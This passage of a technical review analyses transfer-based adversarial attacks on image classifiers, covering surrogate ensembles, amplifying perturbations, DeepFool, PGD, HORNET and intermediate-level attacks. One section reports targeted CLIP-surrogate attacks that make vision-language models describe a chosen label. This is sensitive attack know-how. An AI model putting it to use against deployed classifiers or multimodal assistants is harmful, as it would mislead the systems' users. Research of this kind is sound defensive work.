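Chen and Vorobeychik suggest that each surrogate's gradient reflects some features peculiar to that model and others that the models share. When the attacker adds the gradients, the peculiar features tend to cancel and the shared ones add up, so the perturbation works better on an unseen model. This is the same idea as the split into common and private parts in the previous section, and would also explain why the gains slow down.

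There is independent evidence that models have such peculiarities. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates trained similarly from different random starting weights. For each surrogate, it computed 100 separate perturbations of every source image, 10,000 in all, and estimated how likely they were to transfer. The estimates differed noticeably between the two surrogates, so random starting weights alone can make a surrogate better or worse for a given image.

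Chen and Vorobeychik did not measure the cancellation itself, and their results could have another cause. One of the eight surrogates might resemble the held-out models much more closely than the rest. It would be one of the eight single models, but it would belong to half of the four-model ensembles and to the only eight-model ensemble. Average success could then rise with ensemble size because larger ensembles are more likely to include it. Comparing only the ensembles that leave it out would distinguish the two explanations, and experiment 6 already covers all of those ensembles.

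In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues found that success rates for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of surrogate models. An attacker with two surrogates may therefore do much better or worse than the average two-model ensemble in experiment 7.

### From equal size to equal success

Chen and Vorobeychik recommend taking perturbations from a small ensemble and amplifying them. They consider a somewhat larger perturbation acceptable if it avoids the extra computation of attacking a large ensemble.

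Experiment 7 compares success rates at a fixed perturbation size, so it does not establish how much larger a small ensemble's perturbations must be to match the success rate of a large one. An attacker choosing between enlarging existing examples and generating new ones from a larger ensemble needs that figure, and calculating it requires knowing how quickly success rises with size. Suppose, hypothetically, that at a magnitude of 2.37 a two-model ensemble succeeds on 70% of images and an eight-model ensemble on 80%. If the smaller ensemble gains ten percentage points for every 10% of extra size, it catches up at a magnitude of about 2.6. If its success curve is nearly flat there, it may need twice the size or never catch up.

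The straight-line model from the previous section gives an idea of how much the two answers can differ. Under its assumptions, if the single surrogates' boundaries are all equally distant, DeepFool has to go A(8) times as far to cross the boundary of an eight-surrogate ensemble as to cross the boundary of one surrogate. An attacker must therefore multiply a single-model perturbation by A(8) to make it as large as the eight-model one. Its direction is still worse by the same factor, so the attacker must multiply by A(8) again to match the ensemble's effect on the target. With a cosine of 0.25 between the models' gradients, the total factor is 1.7 for equal size and 2.9 for equal success. With a cosine of 0.14, they are 2.0 and 4.0.

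Chen and Vorobeychik could have measured the second factor directly with the perturbations they already had. For each ensemble, they could have scaled up the perturbations by increasing amounts, tested the resulting images on the two held-out models, and found the scale at which the success rate reached that of the eight-model ensemble. This would have required only forward passes.

*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) compares attacks by the size of the perturbation they need to fool the target. An attack on the surrogate supplies a direction u, scaled so that its L2 norm is √N for an image x of N values. The measure is the smallest distance d at which the target misclassifies x + d · u. Because of the scaling, d is the root mean square change per value. Every image for which such a distance exists counts as a success. The definition assumes that d can be found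 exactly, but a real attacker would estimate it by trying several distances on the target, which takes a few queries. Dividing the single-surrogate distance by the ensemble distance would give the amplification factor needed to apply Chen and Vorobeychik's advice.

Liu and colleagues had used a similar measure before Chen and Vorobeychik, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They moved 100 ImageNet photographs along VGG-16's gradient in steps of 0.1 until both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 misclassified them. This worked for every photograph, but the largest root mean square deviation needed was almost 81 on the 0–255 scale. At such sizes the direction hardly matters, because random noise alone causes many misclassifications. Noise with a deviation of about 37 already made ResNet-152 misclassify a third of the photographs. Comparing attacks at equal success rates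 is therefore informative only when moderate perturbations can reach those rates.

They also found that enlarging a perturbation by a larger factor does not always make the attack more likely to succeed. For one photograph, ResNet-152's answer became wrong at a small distance along the gradient, then right, wrong and right again, before it stayed wrong. An attacker who amplified that perturbation without checking the result could turn a success into a failure. This is why Liu and colleagues searched in small steps instead of repeatedly halving an interval, which is faster but only works if there is a single crossing point. Over thousands of images these reversals may average out, so the success rate can rise smoothly even though the answers for individual images switch back and forth.

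### How the design affects the comparison

The published DeepFool algorithm stops when the surrogate's label differs from the one it gave the original image, even if that first label was wrong. An implementation that checks against the true label returns an image unchanged if the surrogate already misclassifies it. If Chen and Vorobeychik used such an implementation, the perturbations of these images remain zero at any scaling factor, and the images fool the target only if it also misclassifies the originals. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so a single surrogate probably leaves more images unchanged than an ensemble of eight does. If a single surrogate misclassified 9% of the originals and the ensemble 7%, this could account for about two percentage points of the difference in experiment 7. The effect is likely to be small, but it would put smaller ensembles at a disadvantage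 unrelated to the direction of their perturbations.

Where DeepFool stops matters more. Zhang and Li list small perturbations among its strengths and low success against unseen models among its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues saw the same with another method in 2016. When an optimiser found very small perturbations, with a deviation of about 1.2 to 1.6, other networks still classified between 84% and 100% of the images correctly. An attacker who starts with examples that so rarely fool other networks gains a lot by amplifying them.

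The experiment also omits an obvious alternative, a fixed-budget attack on the same two surrogates with the same noise magnitude of 2.37. Ten steps of PGD would take 20 gradient evaluations, while DeepFool with ten classes takes about 40 backward passes if it needs two steps. The fixed-budget attack would therefore need no more computation, and it could use the full noise magnitude to search for a better direction. Chen and Vorobeychik compare amplification with a larger ensemble, but DeepFool users may want to try a different attack on their existing models first.

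Measuring perturbation size by noise magnitude (the average absolute change) probably favours the smaller ensembles, if it has any effect. Gradients from a single network tend to have a few very large values, and averaging over several networks evens them out. Of two perturbations with the same average absolute change, the more uneven one has the larger L2 norm. If single-model perturbations followed a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with long tails) and the eight-model ones a normal distribution, the single-model ones would have an L2 norm about 13% larger in experiment 7. The single-model perturbations still transferred less well, so the advantage of the larger ensembles would have been greater if Chen and Vorobeychik had equalised L2 norms.

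The held-out models also had the same architecture and training data as the surrogates, which probably made transfer easier than it would be for most attackers. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) reports that adding surrogates under unchanged attack settings tended to raise success, and that the large jumps usually came when the added model was from the target's family. For example, success against VGG-16 rose sharply when VGG-19 was added to three surrogates from other families. No such jump can occur in Chen and Vorobeychik's experiments because every surrogate already shares the target's architecture.

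Yet sharing an architecture does not guarantee easy transfer. Liu and colleagues noted in 2016 that examples made on one ResNet did not necessarily work better on another ResNet than examples made on VGG-16. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports experiments in which surrogates from an intermediate stage of training produced stronger attacks than surrogates with the target's architecture and training procedure, which researchers had treated as the worst case for a defender. Small ensembles could therefore do better than they did in Experiment 7.

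Similarity among the surrogates also matters, because near-identical models add little to an ensemble. At equal perturbation size, an ensemble of several architectures would probably outperform a single surrogate by a wider margin than Chen and Vorobeychik's ensembles did. Their advice is therefore most plausible for closely related models, and applying it to mixed ensembles is a guess.

### How much computing the advice saves

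Chen and Vorobeychik argue that small ensembles need less computing but give no timings. At the earlier estimate of 160 backward passes per image, an attack on eight surrogates takes 1.6 million passes for the whole test set, compared with 200,000 for a single surrogate. ResNet-20 is so small that a modern graphics card could probably run either attack in minutes.

Training the surrogates takes much more computation than generating the adversarial examples. If each surrogate went through the 50,000 training images 100 times, training it took 5 million gradient evaluations, and training eight took 40 million. An attacker who has to train their own surrogates therefore saves far more computation by training fewer of them than by computing fewer gradients afterwards.

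Later measurements show that computing time rises less than proportionally with the number of models. Yang and colleagues ran a momentum attack in 4.5 minutes with three surrogates and 5.4 minutes with four, so a third more gradient evaluations took 20% more time. Memory use rose by 38%, from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. The fourth surrogate raised the average success rate over eight targets from 40.6% to 45.2%.

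Yang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the computation without enlarging the perturbation. Their attack has four surrogates but uses only two in each iteration, and it varies the pair from one iteration to the next. It used 11.2 gigabytes and took 3.1 minutes, 57% of the time the full four-model attack took. Its average success was 44.4%, within a percentage point of the full attack. Rotating the surrogates therefore avoids much of the computation of a large ensemble at the same perturbation budget, whereas Chen and Vorobeychik treated accepting more noise as the only way to avoid it. Rotation does not reduce the computation needed to train the four models.

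Chen and Vorobeychik took the magnitude of 2.37 from the eight-model attack, which is the computation their advice is meant to avoid. An attacker could instead run the large ensemble on a small sample of images and use the resulting magnitude for the rest, which would take little computation for anyone who already has the models.

### Replications and related comparisons

No one appears to have published a replication of experiment 7. Yao and colleagues come closest in their choice of models. Their 18-surrogate attacks also use CIFAR-10 and networks with different L2 penalties (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01). They found that success on a held-out ResNet-18 rose consistently as they added models. But they added simple feed-forward networks first and convolutional networks afterwards. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so the added surrogates became more like the target as the ensemble grew. They also used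 a momentum attack and did not enlarge any finished perturbations.

The untargeted attacks of Liu and colleagues in 2016 give a more informative comparison, because the single-surrogate perturbations were larger. The average root mean square deviation was 22.9 with one ImageNet network as the surrogate and 17.4 with four. The table gives the share of 100 photographs that each held-out network misclassified. The single surrogates are the same four networks that make up the ensemble.

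| Target | Success with one surrogate (range over four) | Success with all four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% |

The ensemble did better than the single surrogate in 19 of the 20 comparisons and tied in the other (VGG-16 against GoogLeNet). On average, a single surrogate succeeded on about 80% of images and the ensemble on 97%, although the single-surrogate perturbations were 32% larger. For these networks, making the perturbation a third larger was not enough to replace three additional surrogates. This is consistent with the straight-line model, which implies that the perturbation would have to be about twice as large when the cosines between the networks' gradients are near zero, as they are here.

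This comparison also has limits, and one is that each percentage point represents a single photograph. Liu and colleagues obtained the larger perturbations by taking larger steps during the attack, not by multiplying finished ones, so strictly speaking they compared two kinds of regeneration. The ensemble attack also used 400 gradient evaluations per image instead of 100, and some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Still, the comparison uses quite different architectures, and its result agrees in direction with experiment 7, even though the difference in perturbation size put the ensemble at a disadvantage.

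Another experiment fixes success and lets size vary, as Chen and Vorobeychik advise, but its attack also queries the target. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes an attack that starts from an image the target already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, using surrogates to choose promising directions. After 10,000 queries, the median L2 norm of the perturbation in untargeted attacks was 1.66 with one ResNet-18 surrogate and 0.98 with five, a ratio of 1.7. In targeted attacks it was 20.46 with one and 8.39 with five, a ratio of 2.4. The untargeted median rose slightly between three and four surrogates. These ratios are weak evidence about a single amplified perturbation, because this attack uses the target's answers to correct its direction thousands of times. They do suggest that how much extra surrogates shrink the perturbation depends heavily on the attacker's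 goal, even when the surrogates all have the same architecture.

Most later work varies perturbation size and ensemble size separately. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), a typical example, uses four surrogate models and a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale in its main experiments. One additional test changes the budget, and another raises the number of surrogates to six and then eight. Measuring how much a larger perturbation can make up for a smaller ensemble would require varying both in the same test, comparing small ensembles at large budgets with large ensembles at small ones.

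## Experiments that change the size of the perturbation

Most experiments on perturbation size keep the surrogates fixed, which makes the effect of size easier to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name and also measured the effect of enlarging finished perturbations.

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had hidden layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation of every test image that would change the network's answer. These perturbations had a root mean square deviation of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about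 15 on the 0–255 scale. They then enlarged every perturbation to a deviation of 0.1 (about 25) without computing new gradients, and tested both the original and enlarged versions on the other two networks.

| Computed on | Tested on | Training data | Error at 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 6% | 43% |
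| B | C | different halves | 5% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8% | 50% |

Enlarging the perturbations raised the average error from 10% to 56%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced an error of less than 3%, compared with about 2% on the unchanged digits, so size alone does not explain the increase. The original perturbations had a useful direction but were too small.

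Szegedy and colleagues describe the enlargement as 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two-thirds. The 40% figure may come from dividing the added 0.04 by the final size. Their formula also has no clipping step, and the digit images are mostly pure black and white, so some of the enlarged images probably contained pixel values outside the valid range.

The experiment is unusually favorable to amplification because it starts from minimum-norm perturbations, which benefit most from being enlarged. The networks also seem to have been very similar. In a linear model with equally distant boundaries, a perturbation enlarged by two-thirds fools the target only if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.6 with the target's gradient. That enlargement was enough for nearly every image between A and B, whereas the cosines measured between large photograph classifiers are close to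 zero.

### Larger budgets on digits

Demontis and colleagues call minimum-norm attacks, such as the one just described, "minimum-distance" attacks and fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence" attacks. They expect maximum-confidence examples to transfer better because these can still work when the two models' boundaries differ more.

Demontis and colleagues give a second reason. The loss of a weakly regularised surrogate can have narrow peaks close to the original image, and an attack may stop at one of them. Such a peak can disappear when the same kind of model is trained on different data, and an example that depends on it then fails. They relied on earlier work for the claim that high-confidence examples have an advantage, and studied how maximum-confidence attacks behave as the budget grows, but did not compare the two kinds of attack directly.

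Their digit experiment used only eights and nines. They trained ten kinds of surrogate and twelve kinds of target on separate sets of 5,900 digits, attacked 1,000 test digits, and repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data. They limited the perturbations to L2 norms of up to 5. For an image of 784 pixels, norms of 1, 2 and 5 correspond to root mean square deviations of about 9, 18 and 46 on the 0–255 scale. Averaged over all the surrogates and targets, the error was 18% at a norm of 1, 48% at 2 and 87% at 5. Attacks using surrogates trained on a fifth as many digits were no less effective (18%, 50% and 90%), which matters to an attacker with limited resources for training.

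The averages do not show the large differences between surrogates. The table gives the error of one target, a regularised neural network that misclassified 2% of the unchanged digits.

| Surrogate | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 5% | 12% | 60% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 14% | 59% | 100% |
| Neural network, not regularised | 10% | 46% | 98% |
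| The target itself (full access) | 21% | 73% | 100% |

The strongly regularised SVM achieved with a perturbation budget of 2 what the weakly regularised one achieved with a budget of 5. Choosing the better surrogate therefore had the same effect as making the perturbation two and a half times as large, and it required no extra gradient evaluations.

Demontis and colleagues ran the attack afresh at each budget, but for the two linear SVMs this is equivalent to enlarging a smaller perturbation. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the best perturbation keeps its direction as the budget grows, and any pixel that reaches black or white stays there. Multiplying the smaller perturbation and clipping the result therefore gives the same image, provided the factor is large enough to use up the new budget after clipping. So for the strongly regularised SVM, doubling the perturbation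 size from 1 to 2 raised the target's error from 14% to 59%.

The error rises less steeply for some targets. Against one of the random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), the same SVM's perturbations produced an error of 53% at a budget of 1, 56% at 2 and 75% at 5. With two classes, 53% is already no better than guessing. Demontis and colleagues traced this to the trees' thresholds. One tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Since an L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, even a small perturbation crosses many such thresholds, and doubling it adds almost no further error.

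Szegedy and colleagues' deviations of 0.06 and 0.1 correspond to L2 norms of about 1.7 and 2.8. The error of the neural network in the table rises fastest in roughly this range, so their large gain may be partly due to the range they tested. The tasks are different, though, and the comparison is only approximate.

Demontis and colleagues used photographs of faces only to study poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, so there is no comparable curve for faces.

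### Malware features cannot be multiplied

Demontis and colleagues' other experiment on evading a classifier used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Yes-or-no features describe each app, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a suspicious web address. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features. They measured perturbation size by the number of features changed, from 0 to 30, and counted how many of 1,000 malicious apps the target then classified as harmless.

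If an attack changes ten of an app's binary features from 0 to 1, multiplying the perturbation by 1.5 would set them to 1.5, which is not a valid value, and clipping would set them back to 1. To enlarge the perturbation, the attacker has to change more features. The attack can choose them by ranking the features by how strongly each affects the surrogate's loss and going further down the list. The ranking never changes for a linear surrogate, so adding features requires no new gradient, but for a neural network it can change after each addition.

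Some changes are also ruled out because the app must keep working. Demontis and colleagues allowed features to be added but not removed, so the attack had to skip any feature whose removal would have helped. Their plots suggest that with 30 added features, the average evasion rate was roughly 30% to 60%, depending on the surrogate. Random forests, which were very fragile on digits, were much more robust here, because an attack that changes only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

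Although both are written as ε, a malware budget of 30 features and an image budget of 16 grey levels measure different quantities, so an amplification factor measured on images cannot be used to predict the factor for malware.

### Multiplying, re-optimising and asking for confidence

An attacker can multiply a finished perturbation, optimise again under a larger budget, or require the surrogate to be more confident of the wrong label. These three methods are easy to confuse because they give the same result in a linear model. If a linear surrogate's score for the right class starts at 3 and falls by 1 per unit of L2 distance, a minimum-norm attack stops after 3 units. Multiplying that perturbation by 1.5, running a new attack with a budget of 4.5, and requiring a score of −1.5 all produce the same image.

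In a neural network, the three methods can produce different images, because new gradients can change the direction of the perturbation. They also divide the extra size differently among images. Multiplying every perturbation by the same factor enlarges each one in proportion to its original size. A fixed budget allows every image the same maximum perturbation. A confidence requirement adds little to images that the surrogate easily misclassifies and more to the rest.

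Szegedy and colleagues tested multiplication, scaling all perturbations to the same size rather than by the same factor. Demontis and colleagues tested re-optimisation. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the surrogate's confidence, because a larger budget raises both that confidence and the size of the perturbation.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) varied the step size of a momentum attack on ResNet-18, using 1,600 adversarial examples and 20 steps throughout. Raising the step size from 0.002 to 0.008 made the attack fool the surrogate more often, cutting the surrogate's accuracy from 5.9% to 0.6%. But fewer examples transferred to three target networks, whose average accuracy rose from 39% to 48%. These figures measure accuracy rather than confidence, but they suggest that an attack's effect on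 its own surrogate can be a poor guide to how well it transfers. Dong and colleagues' comparison of I-FGSM with FGSM showed the same pattern. Confidence probably helps mainly when it comes with a larger perturbation or a surrogate whose loss is smooth.

### Reusing a finished example as a guide

The intermediate level attack, the main proposal of Huang and colleagues, falls between enlarging an existing adversarial example and generating a new one. It uses a finished example to guide a few more steps on the same surrogate, keeping the perturbation within the original size limit.

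It works on the values that the network computes at a middle layer. Let F(x) be these values for image x, and let x′ be the finished example. The difference F(x′) − F(x) is the guide. The attack then starts again from the original image and looks for a new example x″ that solves

maximise over x″: (F(x″) − F(x)) · (F(x′) − F(x)), with x″ within ε of x

The product is large when the new change at the middle layer is large and points roughly the same way as the guide. Huang and colleagues reason that a larger perturbation usually transfers better, but that enlarging it in the image makes it easier to see. At a middle layer, size and visibility are less closely linked, and the change can grow a great deal while every pixel stays within its limit. In this sense the attack amplifies the change inside the network, though it needs new gradients to find an image that produces the amplified change.

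In the main tests, the baseline attack ran for 20 steps, while the new method used ten baseline steps to make the guide and ten of its own to follow it. The second ten take slightly less computation because they can stop at the middle layer. An attacker who already has a finished example needs only the second ten. The perturbation limit was 0.015 in the L∞ norm, or about 4 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the images came from CIFAR-10. Each of four networks served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as targets. The table averages the targets' accuracy over the twelve pairs, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

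| Baseline attack | Baseline alone | With the intermediate level attack |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 47% | 29% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 37% | 31% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 40% |

The first two baselines use the same pixel budget and number of steps as the new examples, so the gain must come from the direction of the perturbation or from fuller use of the budget. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the baseline, the new examples transferred much better but fooled the surrogate less often (its accuracy was 7.6%, compared with 3.3% on the baseline's examples).

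The DeepFool figures are harder to interpret. Unlike DeepFool, the intermediate level attack can use the whole budget, so part of the improvement probably comes from size alone. Huang and colleagues did not scale the DeepFool perturbations up to the same budget. That comparison would have shown someone with a stock of DeepFool examples what the additional gradient evaluations add beyond plain amplification.

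On ImageNet, with a larger perturbation budget of 0.06, Huang and colleagues compared the method with two attacks designed to transfer. The first randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, two related networks were 50% and 55% accurate under this attack, and the method lowered their accuracy to 27% and 29%. The second attack disturbs all layers at once, and the method's gain over it was about 5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the second attack because its code was not public.

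The choice of layer matters a good deal. Under the proposed rule, the attacker uses only the surrogate to measure how much the attack enlarges the change at each layer, then picks the latest layer that still shows a peak. In most of the tests, this was the best layer or close to it. A version of the objective with separate terms for size and direction lowered the targets' accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Its best setting also differed between targets, and an attacker without queries could not find it.

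In one test, they replaced the I-FGSM guide with a perturbation that fooled all four networks, which strengthened the attack, especially at early layers. The better guide made little difference at later layers, where the I-FGSM perturbation was already closer to the shared direction. The four networks included the targets, so a real attacker would gain less. Still, the result suggests that a middle layer of one surrogate can supply some of the shared direction that an attacker would otherwise need more models to find.

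The objective does not penalise a new change for turning away from the guide. If the guide is (2, 1), a change of (4, 2) scores 10, and so does (5, 0), which is longer but points in a different direction. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) keeps the two stages and can also start from the examples of any baseline attack, but it projects the new change onto a range of middle-layer changes instead of a single one. Li and colleagues, whose VGG-19 test showed the harm that turning away from the guide can do, consider such turns unavoidable in two-stage methods. Their 2023 method therefore seeks a good direction and a large change at the middle layer in a single optimisation. It cannot reuse old examples, so the attacker has to generate new ones, though still with one surrogate.

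### Shrinking a perturbation with the target's help

An attacker can also look for the smallest perturbation that still transfers. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) does this using attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD. For each image, HORNET runs the attack on the surrogate with a very small budget and submits the result to the target. If the target still classifies the image correctly, HORNET doubles the budget and runs the attack again. Once an example succeeds, HORNET repeatedly halves the interval between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. It stops after 20 queries and returns the successful example with the smallest perturbation.

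HORNET needs the target's answer to each query, but not its gradients or probabilities. Because it relies on repeated queries, which a pure transfer attack does not, it is useless against a target that the attacker can try only once.

For a given budget, HORNET produces the same perturbation as PGD. It lowers the average budget by giving each image no more than it needs. Suppose half the images need a budget of 4 and half need 12. A uniform budget of 12 fools the target on all of them, and HORNET would do the same with an average of 8, a third less. If all the images needed about the same budget, HORNET would barely lower the average.

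HORNET's published success rates are far higher than those of minimum-norm attacks. With an undefended CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate, DeepFool's examples fooled four defended targets in 0.1% to 5.4% of cases, while HORNET with PGD averaged 98%. But DeepFool had no queries and stopped at the surrogate's boundary, whereas HORNET was allowed 20 queries and could in principle enlarge the perturbation until it covered the full range from black to white. A fairer comparison would use the same 20 queries to scale up DeepFool's finished perturbations, but Wu and colleagues do not include one. They compare HORNET with an older search that raises the budget in steps of 0.02 up to 0.3, which averaged 75% with PGD.

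It is unclear how much HORNET reduces perturbation size in practice. Against an adversarially trained target, Wu and colleagues report a median L∞ perturbation of 0.24 for the older search and 0.005 for HORNET, both using PGD. These figures are inconsistent, because if PGD could fool that target within 0.005 on half the images, the older search should usually have succeeded at its first step of 0.02. HORNET's medians for the defended targets are also almost identical to its median for attacking the surrogate itself (0.004), so one set of figures is probably wrong. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the median perturbation fell as Wu and colleagues allowed more queries, with most of the benefit coming within the first five to seven.

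By construction, shrinking the perturbation does not reduce the success rate against the queried target, but it may well reduce it against other models. The final example lies close to that target's decision boundary, just as a DeepFool example lies close to the surrogate's, so by Demontis and colleagues' reasoning it should transfer poorly to a third model. Wu and colleagues did not test this. Even a retrained version of the same target might classify many of the images correctly.

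HORNET also takes a lot of computation, because it repeats the whole attack for every query. With 40 steps per attack, the default in one of the libraries that Wu and colleagues used, 20 queries take 800 gradient evaluations per image, as many as a single 40-step attack on twenty surrogates. Scaling one finished perturbation up and down would need the same number of queries but only the original 40 gradient evaluations. HORNET's FGSM variant comes close to testing this, because an FGSM perturbation keeps its direction at every budget. It fooled three of the defended targets in 95% to almost 100% of cases, much like the PGD variant. PGD scored better on a measure that also takes perturbation size into account, as expected if new gradients find better directions, but that measure depends on the same doubtful sizes.

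HORNET uses binary search, so it may also return a larger perturbation than necessary for images like the one on which Liu and colleagues saw ResNet-152's prediction switch back and forth.

Wu and colleagues also let HORNET use several surrogates. It attacks each one separately and keeps the smallest example that fools the target, so this is not an ensemble in the usual sense, which would combine the surrogates' gradients. Against the two hardest CIFAR-10 targets, success under the L∞ norm with a refined version of PGD rose from 70% to 96% and from 54% to 98%. Some of this gain may come from more attempts, because each additional surrogate gives the attacker another set of examples to try.

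## Experiments that change the number of surrogate models

At a fixed perturbation budget, adding surrogates raises the success rate, but each one adds less than the one before. Liu and colleagues measured the rate of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, using ensembles of up to 64 image classifiers. Other experiments suggest that an attacker can get much of the benefit without running every model at every step.

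### The logarithmic law

The 64 surrogates were public networks ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding small filters across it as convolutional networks do. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 images with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, aiming at five labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and tested the results on seven networks outside the ensemble. They increased the ensemble from 1 surrogate to 64, choosing the members at random each time. For K surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

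success rate = α log K + C

C is the success rate with a single surrogate, because log 1 is 0. It varies with the label, the target and the attack settings. The slope, α, measures how much a larger ensemble raises the success rate. For a given label, targets with the same architecture had the same slope.

Doubling the ensemble from K to 2K models raises the success rate by α log 2K − α log K = α log 2, whatever K is. The first doubling takes one extra model and the sixth takes 32, so each equal gain requires twice as many extra models as the last. Suppose one surrogate succeeds on 20% of images and each doubling adds ten percentage points. Eight surrogates would then reach 50% and 64 would reach 80%, but reaching 90% would take another 64. The line must eventually flatten, since the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

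The fitted lines typically miss the measured success rates by 5 or 6 percentage points (the square root of the published mean squared errors). With only 100 images, chance alone produces errors of up to 5 points, so the data support a roughly logarithmic rise but don't rule out a somewhat different curve. Liu and colleagues fitted the target's loss with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which means that each doubling of the number of surrogates lowers the loss by the same amount. They describe this fall as exponential, but an exponential fall would be much faster.

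Their attack runs for 40 steps, and at each step it computes every surrogate's gradient on several copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies. Yang and colleagues use 20 copies for the same alteration. With 20 copies, the attack needs 800 gradient evaluations per image for one surrogate and 51,200 for 64 surrogates.

The success rate also rose with the logarithm of the ensemble size against six defended targets, although the surrogates had no such defences. Larger ensembles improved the attack by more than 20% against adversarially trained networks and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each input.

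### Why plain averaging falls behind

Liu and colleagues found this straight line only for attacks designed to reduce disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. The ordinary momentum attack did worse. They attribute this to gradient conflict, the shrinking of the averaged gradient mentioned earlier, and say the optimisation stagnates completely.

That description seems too strong. In their own comparison of attacks, the momentum attack's success rate still rose with ensemble size, though less than the other attacks' rates did. Yang and colleagues averaged the logits of up to 20 surrogates in a momentum attack with a perturbation budget of 16, and the success rate rose consistently before levelling off.

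The momentum attack divides the average gradient by its L1 norm and then uses only the signs, so making the gradient a thousand times shorter does not change how far each pixel moves. An unstable direction is a more likely problem than a short gradient. Suppose that three surrogates' gradients at one pixel are +5, −3 and −1.9. Their sum is +0.1, so the attack brightens the pixel. If the second gradient changes to −3.2 at the next step, the sum becomes −0.1 and the new gradient points towards darkening the pixel. Momentum dampens such reversals, but it cannot produce a consistent direction if the average gradients do not have one.

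Liu and colleagues obtained their main results with the common weakness attack (CWA). CWA moves the image slightly along the first surrogate's gradient, then from there along the second's, and so on through the ensemble. The total displacement gives the direction of the actual step. The attack is meant to find an image around which all the surrogates' losses are flat and their individual optima lie close together. Adding the altered copies raised CWA's success rate by another 6 to 26 percentage points in a test with two labels and three targets.

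As the ensemble grew, the perturbations also began to look like the chosen class. This fits Chen and Vorobeychik's idea that averaging preserves the features that models share, but the evidence is weak because Liu and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye.

### How a larger budget hides the ensemble's advantage

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to lower the perturbation budget to 2 to see the law. At larger budgets the success rate soon reaches 100%, so adding more surrogates makes no measurable difference. Reporting only untargeted success at a large budget therefore doesn't show whether an ensemble is good or mediocre.

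Amplification is most useful when the starting perturbation is small. With a cosine of 0.006 between the models' gradients, the straight-line formula implies that a single surrogate needs 6.8 times the perturbation to match 64 surrogates. A starting budget of 2 would grow to about 14, which is still below the common limit of 16, but a budget of 8 would grow to 54, far above it.

In a targeted experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the perturbation budget while keeping the same 12 CLIP image encoders as surrogates. Each encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the attack alters the image so that its list resembles that of an image of the chosen label. The attacked models included three publicly downloadable ones that describe images in words (Llama 3.2 90B, Pixtral Large and DeepSeek-VL 7B). Averaged over these three models and the five labels, the description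 mentioned the chosen label for 40% of images at a budget of 8 and 80% at a budget of 16.

Gaining 40 percentage points by adding models would take a lot of computing. If each doubling of the ensemble added ten points, it would take four doublings, from 12 surrogates to 192. However, this measure of success includes cases where the model also mentions noise in the image. A stricter measure that excludes these gave success rates about 10% lower at a budget of 8, and the difference may well be greater at 16. The attack was also run afresh at each budget, so the experiment measures the effect of perturbation size when examples are regenerated, not when existing ones are amplified.

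### Drawing a few surrogates from a large pool

Yang and colleagues' method of rotating the surrogates between steps is called the Selective Ensemble Attack. The pool had only four models in the earlier test, but it has 20 convolutional networks in their main experiments.

At each of ten steps, the attack picks four of the 20 surrogate models at random, averages their logits and takes an ordinary momentum step within a perturbation budget of 16. This requires 40 gradient evaluations per image, the same number as an attack with four fixed surrogates, whereas running all 20 at every step requires 200.

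Each model has a 0.8 chance of being left out of one draw and a 0.8¹⁰ chance of being left out of all ten, so the attack uses about 20 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 17.9 different models on average. Momentum probably helps to combine them. With μ = 1, the contribution of every earlier step keeps its full weight, so the last step still reflects the surrogates drawn in the first.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

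| Targets | Four fixed surrogates | Four drawn from 20 at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Two vision transformers | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Four defended models | 73% | 89% | 94% |
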